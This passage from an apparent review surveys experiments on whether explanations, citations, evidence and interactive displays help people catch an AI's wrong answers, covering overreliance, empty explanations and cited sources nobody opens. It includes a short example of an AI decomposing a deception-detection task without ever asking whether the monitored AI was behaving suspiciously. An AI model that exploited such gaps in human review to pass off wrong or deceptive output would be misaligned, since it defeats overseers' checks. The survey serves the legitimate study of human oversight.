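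Lay people may not know what predicts success on the bar exam, and someone who trains lawyers might have been harder to fool. The groups were also small, and none of them saw information that would have exposed the model, so the experiment can't show whether irrelevant detail is more persuasive than useful detail. It also doesn't test interactivity, because the three displays differed in content, not in what people could do with them. It is still relevant to interactive displays because they often add charts and background information along with the controls.

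### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation can be persuasive even if it contains no information. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier research by Eiband and colleagues, who found that empty justifications could affect trust about as much as real ones. Spillner and colleagues then tested whether such explanations also change what people accept.

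In one study, researchers asked 80 people whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last. After judging ten songs, participants saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers. The researchers had set the AI to be right only half the time. Half of the participants also read explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line from each song's lyrics. One explanation praised the singer's "emotive delivery", although the AI had supposedly seen only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. No participant pointed out this kind of mistake.

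People who read the explanations reported somewhat more trust, with a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for people who didn't. But when the AI disagreed with them, people in both groups switched to its answer about 8% of the time. When switching was a mistake, they switched 7% of the time with explanations and 9% without. None of these differences was significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire.

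People in both groups changed their answers so rarely that there was little room for an effect, so this result doesn't show that empty explanations are harmless. Spillner and colleagues suspect that committing to an answer first made people reluctant to change it. In the bar-exam experiment, by contrast, people saw the model's prediction together with the candidate's profile. Empty explanations may do more harm in that situation, which is also closer to how most people use AI.

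### Data scientists who felt they understood

The evidence so far concerns lay people, whom we might expect to mistake a confident-looking display for a good one. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) looked for the same problem in data scientists. They studied two tools that are now old but were widely used at the time. Both tools chart how much each input, such as a person's age or education, raises or lowers a model's prediction.

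In the first study, 11 data scientists at a large technology company explored a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They worked in a programming notebook, where they could run their own tests. The researchers had deliberately included six common problems. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, so the charts showed a sudden peak in predicted income at 38.

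Participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three different names. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant didn't know why 38 should matter so much but decided it made sense because the chart clearly showed it. Another compared averages in the data, found they agreed with the chart, and took this as confirmation. But the chart came from a model trained on the same altered data, so the two were bound to agree.

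The second study was a survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning, who saw the charts as fixed images. For each type of chart, between 1.9% and 5.6% could accurately explain what the scores on one axis meant, and around half didn't understand them at all. Some participants saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the real charts, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model just as ready for use.

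However, people who were more confident that they understood the charts did tend to read them more accurately (r = .49, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), so their confidence had some basis. People who had more experience or read the charts better were also less willing to put the model into use.

Neither study included a group without the tools, so we don't know whether the data scientists would have found more problems on their own, and they might well have found fewer. The studies do show that experts can feel they understand a display while missing much of what is wrong. In later work, Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners and lay people misused such tools or trusted them too much.

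### Database experts who believed wrong answers

In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) studied AI answers that people could trace through a display. They built LinkQ, a tool for searching knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things, such as a film and its director. The user asks a question in ordinary language, and an AI turns it into a formal database query. LinkQ shows the query as text and as a diagram, lists the items the query refers to, and shows the results. Another diagram at the top of the screen highlights the system's current step, such as searching for an item or writing the query.

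The 14 participants worked in AI and data science, and eight rated themselves experts on knowledge graphs. The researchers warned them that LinkQ would make mistakes, showed them a question that produced an unexpected answer, and placed caution signs next to text written by the AI. They also included questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong.

Despite the warnings, participants often believed wrong answers and sometimes made up reasons for them. When LinkQ gave *Gladiator* as the winner of the Academy Award for best picture in 2023, one participant remembered that the film was old but suggested that its recent sequel might have won. When LinkQ wrongly found no security weaknesses in Google Chrome, another participant, who worked in cybersecurity like the others, reasoned that such a well-supported browser probably had none.

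Li and colleagues mostly blame the diagram of the system's progress, which was also the participants' favourite part of the display. The diagram showed which step the AI was carrying out but not whether it was doing so correctly. Someone who watches the AI search, write a query and summarise the results may assume that the process was careful and the answer is therefore correct.

The experts paid more attention to the diagram of the query than the less experienced users, who almost never looked at the query before running it. If the diagram matched their own idea of how to search for the answer, the experts tended to believe the result, and one was certain of the answer before running the query. Their expertise gave them a reason to trust the output that the less experienced users didn't have.

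The evidence against the diagrams is mostly what people said while they worked. The study had no comparison group without the diagrams, and Li and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers people accepted. Participants may have believed the *Gladiator* answer because it came from a database, or because the AI's summary sounded plausible. Three of the 14 had helped with the tool's early design. The researchers say only that the added transparency may have caused overconfidence.

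Four participants accepted answers without checking further, but seven followed links to the underlying database entries, and five looked up related facts. To check where the 2019 Wimbledon champion was born, for instance, participants first confirmed on a linked page that Novak Djokovic had won. People were less confident in answers they couldn't check this way.

People may also trust an AI's evidence too much when it appears in a plain table. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave five graduate students a chatbot that answered questions about food and disease, with two tables showing the database facts behind each answer. The researchers deliberately introduced errors and warned the students to expect them, but the students still tended to stick to the chatbot's answer and trust the facts in the tables too much. This is weak evidence because the study had only five participants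 and no comparison group, but it suggests that replacing a diagram with a table may not be enough to make people doubt what they see.

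## The view that only independent evidence helps

On a view between the optimists' and the pessimists', a display helps only if reviewers can compare the AI's answer with independent evidence, which gives them a chance to find out that it is wrong. Some LinkQ users, for example, followed links to the underlying database entries, where they could read facts the AI hadn't written. Reviewers who see only the system's own account learn how the AI justifies its answer, but a wrong answer can come with a good justification.

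This view fits the maze experiment well. The drawn route was the AI's account, but the walls beneath it were independent evidence, and the drawing showed people where to look. By contrast, Correll and colleagues' bar-exam display contained nothing that would have revealed the model's flaws.

### Whether the reviewer can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) sets out the argument in full. It considers a person who receives a recommendation from an AI, perhaps with an explanation, and makes the final decision. The hope is that the two will do better together than either would alone. But if the person can't check the recommendation without solving the whole problem, they can only accept it on trust or ignore it. If they always accept it, they are exactly as accurate as the AI, and if they always ignore it, they are only as accurate as they would be without it.

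An explanation that makes checking easy gives the person a better option. They can accept the recommendations that pass the check and work out the rest themselves. If the AI is right with probability q and the person with probability r, their accuracy together is

q + (1 − q) × r.

In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right only 10% of the time. With its help, a person who is right 80% of the time would still improve to 82%, and one who is right 50% of the time would improve to 55%. The formula holds only if the check never fails and the person does as well as usual on the cases the AI gets wrong, though those cases may be harder than average.

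Most explanations in published experiments don't allow this kind of check, because they describe what influenced the AI. Fok and Weld compare two explanations that look alike because both highlight words in a text. In one, the AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, which is enough to verify the answer. In the other, the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words behind its decision. The review praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible, so the highlights could easily mislead a reader who skips the rest.

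Reading the whole review would settle that case, but no evidence can settle some other questions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. The answer depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, so a list of the factors behind the AI's prediction can't show that the prediction is right. The list might reveal a bad reason, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps much, because an AI's reason for a wrong answer often looks sensible. Its reason for a correct answer may also be bad, which would lead the person checking the AI to reject that answer.

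A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none. And if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid route to one doesn't show that the others are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit, though they did not test this. Many real displays show evidence only for the answer the AI chose.

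Fok and Weld also sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the answer. In the five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score also did better than either alone. The sorting may have made the pattern look neater than it is, because Fok and Weld did it themselves after the results were known, and written arguments from an AI appear in both groups. It is easy to say in advance that a drawn route allows a check, but much harder to say whether a paragraph of reasoning does.

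Fok and Weld also see a problem with the usual definition of overreliance, which counts any case where a person accepts a wrong answer from an AI. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. Accepting the AI's answers is the sensible policy, yet researchers would call it overreliance in the rare case where the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld would rather judge reliance by whether the policy was sensible than by how a particular case turned out.

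### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) came close to testing this view directly. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web for evidence about a sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and judged whether the sentence was accurate. The sentences came from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. Ten groups of online workers, averaging about 72 people each, then judged the sentences. Nine groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and one had no help.

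The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was at most 62% confident. It judged 60.5% of these correctly, compared with 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences.

When the fact-checker's judgement was right, people who saw its search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help (p = .009). When its judgement was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, which is not a significant difference. People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and judgement were right 86% of the time when it was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

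Overall, only the group with search results and quotations did significantly better than the group without help, with 73.3% accuracy against 69.3%. (The separate gains of 8 and 2.5 points would imply an overall gain of nearly six points instead of four, so one of the published averages may be slightly off.)

Every version had menus that people could open for more detail, and the researchers warned all the groups that the information could mislead. Since every group could operate the display but saw different information, the differences in their results are good evidence that content matters. But showing independent material wasn't enough, because search results without the selected quotations made no significant difference, whether the fact-checker was right or wrong. The quotations probably helped because the AI had already found the relevant lines. That part of the result supports the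 optimists, since it means less work for the person checking.

People who saw only evidence had no verdict to reject, so the 64.0% does not quite measure how often people catch AI errors. Jain and colleagues also point out that good quotations can accompany a bad judgement. This may be why the evidence did no harm. The result comes from low-confidence sentences, where the AI's reasoning is most likely to be wrong. On sentences where the fact-checker was more confident, some other forms of help did better than evidence alone.

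The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round with the same pool of workers, the accuracy of people without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the low-confidence sentences, and the full display, with reasoning, judgement and confidence, now reduced accuracy (p = .004). More skilled reviewers seem to have needed the evidence less, but the verdict could still mislead them.

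Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried showing people alternatives instead of evidence. Online participants answered questions with help from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, which showed them the two answers it rated most likely, each with a brief explanation. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model was right (p = .006) and a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when it was correct.

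Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of overreliance. Yet the pattern is much the same as the one for evidence in the DeepMind study, where people gained clearly when the AI was right and slightly, with some uncertainty, when it was wrong. The help did not make people do measurably worse in either case. The measurable harm came from the DeepMind displays that combined a single judgement with reasoning or a confidence score. Together, the two studies give stronger grounds for not showing people a single judgement and the case for it than for concluding that only evidence helps.

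### Sources, explanations and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that varied an AI's explanations and sources separately. The researchers asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta suggested an answer to each question and was right on half of them. Sometimes its answer came with a paragraph of explanation, sometimes with three links to web pages, and sometimes with both or neither.

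The table shows the results as catch rates and false alarm rates, with the d′ that follows from the averages.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Confidence when the AI was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 5.61 |

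A negative d′ means that people rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone raised the catch rate by ten points and lowered the false alarm rate, so people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the improvement in the catch rate. People who saw both caught 23.1% of the wrong answers, hardly more than with neither, but they were more confident about those questions than any other group, which is a fairly clear case of false confidence.

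The AI's own explanations did expose some errors, though. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes but then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, and with so few questions, the topics could explain part of the difference.

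In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) examined how people reached the right verdict on a claim when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong. When people had only the explanation, they most often did so by noticing that it contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). When they also had retrieved passages, they relied mainly on those (63.5%) and much less on contradictions (15.9%).

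So the claim that only independent evidence helps is too strong. Someone who knows nothing about South America can still notice that 213 is less than two thirds of 430. But this works only when the AI makes a visible error, and readers may not be looking for one. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that when people were shown deliberately flawed reasoning in experiments, their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the AI's conclusion, and those who agreed more noticed fewer errors.

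### Charts that exposed a biased model

Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions. They accept that explaining how a model works may help someone judge whether the model as a whole is any good. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, studied this with 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants saw seven loan recommendations, with charts of what had influenced each one. In a test, the original model approved loans for 24% of men but only 1.4% of women.

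In the first part of the study, people saw one of six standard chart types. Those who understood the charts better tended to trust the model less (r = −.28). A statistical analysis suggested that understanding reduced trust by making the bias more noticeable.

Kaufman and colleagues ran follow-up experiments to test cause and effect. They took a chart from which people had to infer the effect of each factor, such as age or sex, and added explicit values that appeared on mouse-over. Understanding rose by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, while trust fell by 0.26. Other participants, who saw a fairer model through a clear display, trusted it more than people who saw the biased model through the same display. A clear display therefore moved trust in the right direction in both cases, which pessimists might not have expected.

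In another, less reassuring comparison, Kaufman and colleagues made two versions of a display for the same biased model. In one, moving the mouse over a factor brought up an extra chart of how the prediction would change. The other was simpler and had no axes. People understood both about equally well, but those with the extra charts perceived less bias, by 0.27 standard deviations, and trusted the model more, by 0.20. Mouse-over controls helped to hide the bias here, although they had revealed it in the earlier experiment.

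These effects are mostly small, and the participants rated the model without having to accept or reject its recommendations. Seeing sex listed as a factor may also have alerted people to the possibility of discrimination, as the researchers acknowledge. They might have missed a bias involving a less obvious factor, even with the clearest chart.

### Evidence that the AI selected

Even when the AI did not write the evidence, it often chooses which parts the reviewer sees. Suppose eight of ten trials of a drug found no benefit, and an AI that recommends the drug shows only the other two. Both trials are genuine, but a reviewer who reads them carefully will probably be more convinced that the drug works than one who reads neither.

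The sources in Kim and colleagues' study might have had this flaw, because the researchers produced the material for wrong answers by asking AI systems why those answers were correct. The links still tended to lead to accurate and relevant pages, so people who opened them could find the truth. They would have had less chance of finding it if the AI had selected its sources more one-sidedly.

Even a passage that contains the right answer can mislead. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) describes a question about the number of baseball teams, where readers could have learned from the passage that the answer was 15. Many chose the wrong answer because the passage also contained the phrase "A total of 30 teams play in the National League", which closely matched the question. The AI made this kind of mistake too, and a reviewer misled by the same wording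 can't correct it.

Highlighting may add to the problem. *HoT* (2025) presents a method in which an AI highlights the facts in its input that support its answer. The researchers found that the highlights could raise people's confidence in incorrect answers as well as correct ones, and they advise using highlights to help inspect an answer, not as proof that it is correct.

The AI can also leave out the question that matters. Xu and colleagues had the model break each problem into smaller ones and pass the parts it was unsure about to people. This did not improve results on any of three tests that involved detecting deception. The model divided up the surface content of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and never included a question about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so the human reviewers' answers could not have exposed the deception.

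One remedy would be to show the evidence for competing answers. Jain and colleagues tried a version of this by showing people one full argument that the sentence they were checking was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This neither misled nor helped them. The display had twice as much text as the next longest display, so people may have ignored it. The fact-checker also had no training in arguing for both sides, and a shorter or better pair of arguments might work.

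### Citations that nobody opens

A citation is useful evidence only if someone reads the cited source. Otherwise, it may be much like a check mark that an AI agent puts beside its own work.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults AI-written search answers on nine public issues, from gun control to vaccines. People reported more trust in answers with reference links and were more willing to share them. Invented or broken links had the same effect as valid ones. People clicked more and spent longer on answers with links, but this didn't make them trust the answers with bad links any less.

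In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with links taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, and Ding and colleagues report that this held even when the citations were random, although people trusted those answers less than ones with relevant citations. Five citations did not increase trust more than one did.

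People checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and checking meant only moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (7.55 out of 10 against 7.73). Seeing the address seems to have been enough to remove the reassurance, though the people who checked may have been more sceptical to begin with.

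People's choices between answers provide similar evidence. On *Search Arena* (2025), a public platform where people compare two AI systems that can search the web, users preferred answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, an AI judged whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. In a statistical model of the votes, irrelevant citations had almost as much weight (0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, so users didn't seem to mark answers down for them.

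Some readers are more demanding about citations. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about the scientific literature, reports a clear preference for relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges of research answers preferred fewer but more varied citations, and marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. Readers can spot such a mismatch without opening any of the sources. People who ask research questions may also know the literature better, or care more about it, than the average search engine user.

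All these results concern trust or preference, and nobody had to decide whether a particular answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues' experiment is more informative because it measured both confidence and acceptance. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw sources but didn't open them and 19.5% when there were no sources. People chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open sources. But there is no sign that unopened links made people accept more wrong answers, even though sources made them more confident.

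The studies of trust may therefore exaggerate the harm that citations do, at least when the links are good. Irrelevant or invented links can't lead people to the right answer, but they may reassure people who never open them just as much as good links would. Even with good links, people who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation so that people pay more attention to them. Jain and colleagues went further and put quotations on the screen, which saves the reviewer a click, but the AI still selects them.

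## Whether controlling a display adds anything to seeing it

Zhou and colleagues' maths experiment couldn't show whether the buttons helped, because nobody saw the diagram without them. To find out whether control itself helps, researchers have to give two groups the same content and let only one operate the display.

Few experiments cleanly separate the effect of controlling a display from the effect of seeing it. In those that come closest, control has made little difference to how well people judge, though they often like having it.

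### Controls that add no information

Mosca, Ottley and Chang (2021), in *Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?*, used a type of problem that patients and doctors alike find hard. In a population of 100, six people have a disease, and a test comes back positive for four of them. It also comes back positive for 16 of the 94 healthy people. How many people test positive, and how many of those have the disease? (The answers are 20 and four.)

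Online workers read the problem next to a chart with one icon for each of the 100 people. Colours showed who had the disease and who had tested positive. Some workers saw a fixed chart. Others had checkboxes that let them hide groups, such as everyone who tested negative, until only the icons they needed to count were left. The two charts looked the same until someone used a checkbox, and hiding icons revealed no new information.

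Among 472 people, 57% of those given the fixed chart and 53% of those given the checkboxes got both answers right, which is not a significant difference (p = .41). Only 43% of the people given checkboxes used them. Of those who did, 70% got both answers right, compared with 40% of those who didn't.

Clicking probably wasn't what made these people more accurate. If it had been, the group with checkboxes should have beaten the group without them, unless the checkboxes somehow made the people who ignored them less accurate. It seems more likely that people who were trying harder, or who already understood the problem, were also more inclined to click.

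In a follow-up with 1,980 people, Mosca and colleagues tested five kinds of control, including labels that people could drag onto the chart and words that highlighted the matching icons on mouse-over. None significantly improved accuracy. People who scored well on a test of spatial ability did worse with mouse-over highlighting than with the fixed chart, by about 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 30). The researchers suspect that the highlighting overloaded people who were already working on a hard problem. They took the fixed-chart group from the earlier experiment, which had paid $1.80 instead of $0.80 and explained the chart on a separate page, and these differences may account for part of the gap.

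Neither experiment included an AI, so participants had no wrong AI output to reject. The results bear only on whether control helps people reason with a small chart that fits on one screen. Mosca and colleagues accept that controls are essential when there is too much data to show at once.

*Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000) kept the content the same in a different way. Sixteen military personnel searched a display of terrain for camouflaged targets. Half steered themselves through the terrain, while the other half watched a path someone else had steered. An automated cue pointed to some of the targets and was correct either 100% or 75% of the time.

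Yeh (2000), in the dissertation *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, reports that a cue on the display helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. They missed fewer unexpected targets when the cue was sometimes wrong. Neither steering nor more realistic scenery directly affected how much people trusted the display. But steering took up mental resources, which affected performance when the cues were unreliable.

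With eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on trust. It is plausible, though, that working the controls leaves people less attention for noticing the machine's errors, and that would apply to a complicated tool for reviewing AI output as much as to a terrain display.

### Changing the inputs and watching the answer

The best argument for control comes from "what-if" tools, which let people change an input and see whether the AI's answer changes. A fixed explanation might show that a person's age counted against them. With a what-if tool, the reviewer can try other ages and might find that one extra year reverses the prediction, which would be a good reason to doubt it.

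*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested tools of this kind on three tasks, with 1,296 online workers on each. In the first, people predicted whether a US defendant would break the terms of release before trial. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession from the five that Zhang and colleagues used.

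Half of the cases were unlike those the AI had learned from, or "out of distribution". For example, the researchers trained the AI on defendants aged at least 25 or 26 and also tested it on younger ones. Its accuracy fell by about ten percentage points on the younger defendants and by about seven on biographies shorter than those in its training data. Liu and colleagues hoped people would notice more of its mistakes on such cases, especially if they could question the predictions.

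The static display showed the AI's prediction and used colours to mark which details had counted for or against it. With the interactive display, people could also change a defendant's details using sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. The interactive display also included a table of the weight the AI gave to each detail, so the two displays differed slightly in content.

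The interactive display did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, for familiar or unfamiliar cases. It did not reduce overreliance either. On the pretrial task, people with interactive explanations throughout accepted more of the AI's wrong predictions than any other group, although the difference from the static display was not significant. On both tasks about defendants, people were more likely to say the AI's help was useful when they had the interactive display. Groups that used interactive explanations at any stage took about 12 minutes, compared with seven for the rest.

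The type of case mattered more than the interactive controls. On the pretrial task, people in every group were less likely to make the same mistakes as the AI about younger defendants than about older ones, even when they had no AI help.

Fok and Weld's objection to most explanations may partly explain the lack of benefit. Like those explanations, a what-if tool shows how the AI behaves, not what the defendant will do.

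People may also not know what to try. In pilot interviews with 15 people, some ignored the controls unless prompted, while others played with them at length. One said they knew how the tool worked but not what to do with it. Liu and colleagues then added a video example of its use, so a lack of instructions alone doesn't explain why the main experiment found no benefit.

Some evidence suggests that the controls drew attention to the wrong things. On the pretrial task, people who had used interactive explanations were more likely to say that age and type of offence had influenced their own predictions, and less likely to mention previous convictions, which are a better guide. On the other task about defendants, they mentioned race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues worry that exploring the AI's behaviour strengthened existing biases, but they acknowledge that race was among the stronger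 predictors in that dataset.

### When the answer changes

What-if tools might do better on a task where the answer is easier to check, such as naming a bird in a clear photograph. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues gave this task to 18 people who knew machine learning but were not bird experts. Most were master's or doctoral students.

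The AI divided each photograph into a grid of 49 patches and compared them with its training pictures. The static display showed people the predicted species and five pictures of it, with lines linking the matching patches. With the interactive display, people could also choose which patches the AI should use and see an updated prediction and matching pictures. In one case, the AI misidentified a cardinal as a summer tanager when it used only the body, but identified it correctly when someone added the beak. People then accepted or rejected the AI's original answer.

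About half of the original answers were wrong. The participants made 1,400 decisions between them, and the d′ column follows from the average rates.

| Display | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Overall accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 60.1% | 14.8% | 72.7% | 1.30 |
| Interactive | 59.4% | 13.2% | 73.6% | 1.35 |

People who could steer the AI did so about twice per photograph, but they caught no more of its errors than people who could only view the display. This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of display on AI output that people could accept or reject, and it shows almost no difference. But the study was fairly small, and the birds were mostly centred and easy to see, so telling the AI where to look may not have helped much.

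Changing what the display showed had a bigger effect than letting people control it. An earlier study, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), compared the same static display with several others. People rejected 33.7% of the AI's answers when they saw matching patches, but only 18.5% with a simpler method based on the similarity of whole images. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the patches were much more accurate than those using the other methods. When it was right, they were among the least accurate, so part of the improvement came from rejecting more answers, whether right or wrong, but they still did better overall.

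The similar totals for the interactive and static displays hide something that does favour what-if tools. Nguyen and colleagues divided the results by what happened when people steered the AI:

| Original answer | After steering | People judged it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.8% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong answer | 75.2% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.6% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong answer | 62.1% |
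| Wrong | Changed to the right answer | 65.4% |

People caught more errors when the AI's answer changed. The averages in the two tables imply that roughly a quarter of the right answers changed, compared with somewhere between half and three quarters of the wrong ones, so a change was a good reason to suspect an error. Someone looking at a static display would not have seen the change.

But a stable answer also reassured people, even when it was wrong. They caught 52.6% of the wrong answers that stayed the same after steering, compared with 60.1% of errors with the static display. These extra misses seem to have roughly cancelled out the extra errors people caught when the answer changed. People also rejected 24.8% of the correct answers that changed, compared with 9.2% of those that didn't. People chose when and how to steer, so the photographs in each row may have differed in other ways.

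The warning sign was too weak to use alone. By the same rough estimates, a person who rejected every answer that changed and accepted every answer that stayed the same would have been right between 64% and 73% of the time. The participants were right 73.6% of the time, and they already had the matching pictures to work from.

What-if tools might work better with a less stable AI, or where people know which changes ought to matter. If deleting an irrelevant word from a biography changes the AI's answer from "surgeon" to "teacher", the reader can tell without any expertise that something is wrong. But the reader may not have to make the changes by hand. Software could try a hundred of them and report how often the answer stayed the same, which would give the reader more information than two or three manual attempts.

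### Finding patterns by looking often

People who explore freely also run into coincidences. Suppose that an AI reports that an advertising campaign raised sales, and a reviewer checks this by filtering the data by region, age group, month and so on. Each new view has some chance of showing a striking pattern that means nothing. If that chance is 5% and the views are independent, the chance of finding at least one such pattern in n views is

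1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each view of a display independently has a 5% chance of showing a false pattern, the chance of seeing at least one is 23% after five views and 64% after 20. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, and they require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Someone clicking through a display rarely keeps count of the views and may remember only the one that seemed to settle the matter.

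A coincidence in the data can lead a reviewer to accept a false claim or reject a true one. One reviewer may find that sales rose sharply among young customers in the north and accept the AI's claim that a campaign worked when it had no effect. Another may find a region where sales fell and reject a correct claim. Exploration could therefore increase both overreliance and false alarms, and either reviewer would feel that they had checked.

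A static display can have the same problem, because its designer may have looked through many charts before choosing one. A reviewer can guard against it by deciding beforehand which views would count against the AI's answer, or by checking a surprising pattern in data they haven't explored. The experiments on birds and defendants didn't count false findings of this kind, so they can't show how often the problem affects people who review AI output.

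### Choosing which explanation to see

Many displays let people control which information appears rather than how the AI behaves. Designers hope that people will read an explanation more carefully if they asked for it and won't have to read the ones they don't need.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared several ways of offering this choice. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) In the study, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answers. The AI was right 70% of the time.

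One group saw only the recommendation. Another had a dashboard with tabs for five kinds of explanation, including a ranking of the most influential factors and a tool for changing the applicant's details. Two groups got the same five kinds through a chat window with buttons, and for one of these groups, the chat also referred to the factors each person had said were important. The last group could type questions to a chatbot running on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, which chose among the explanations and reworded them.

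| Display | Kept own right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | Overall accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 min |
| Chat with buttons | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 min |
| Chat adapted to the person | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 min |

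The left-hand results come closest to a catch rate, but they exclude cases where the person's first answer was also wrong. When the AI's advice was wrong, people shown no explanation kept their correct answer 57% of the time, and people shown any of the explanation displays did so much less often. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because people shown explanations also accepted more of the AI's good advice.

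This is a strong result against those displays, but not necessarily against control. All four were interactive, and nobody saw the explanations in a fixed form, so the drop from 57% to 29% could be due entirely to the explanations. The comparison between the dashboard and the chat with buttons is more useful here, since both offered the same five explanations. It shows no significant difference in reliance, trust or understanding. (The paper's abstract says that chat improved trust and understanding, but the tests don't support this.)

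People with the GPT-4 chatbot did significantly worse than those with the dashboard at keeping their own right answers. They were also worse at naming the factors that had influenced the AI most, despite spending nearly twice as long on the study. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which fluent answers make people think they understand the AI better than they do. They inferred this from the results and didn't test it directly. The chatbot also differed from the other displays in its wording as well as in how people controlled it. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations, so the figures for individuals are rough.

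Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) gave students a simpler choice in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. The students picked the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Software recommended one of them and was right 80% of the time. The basic view showed how much weight the software gave each factor. The detailed view added bar charts of how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had included.

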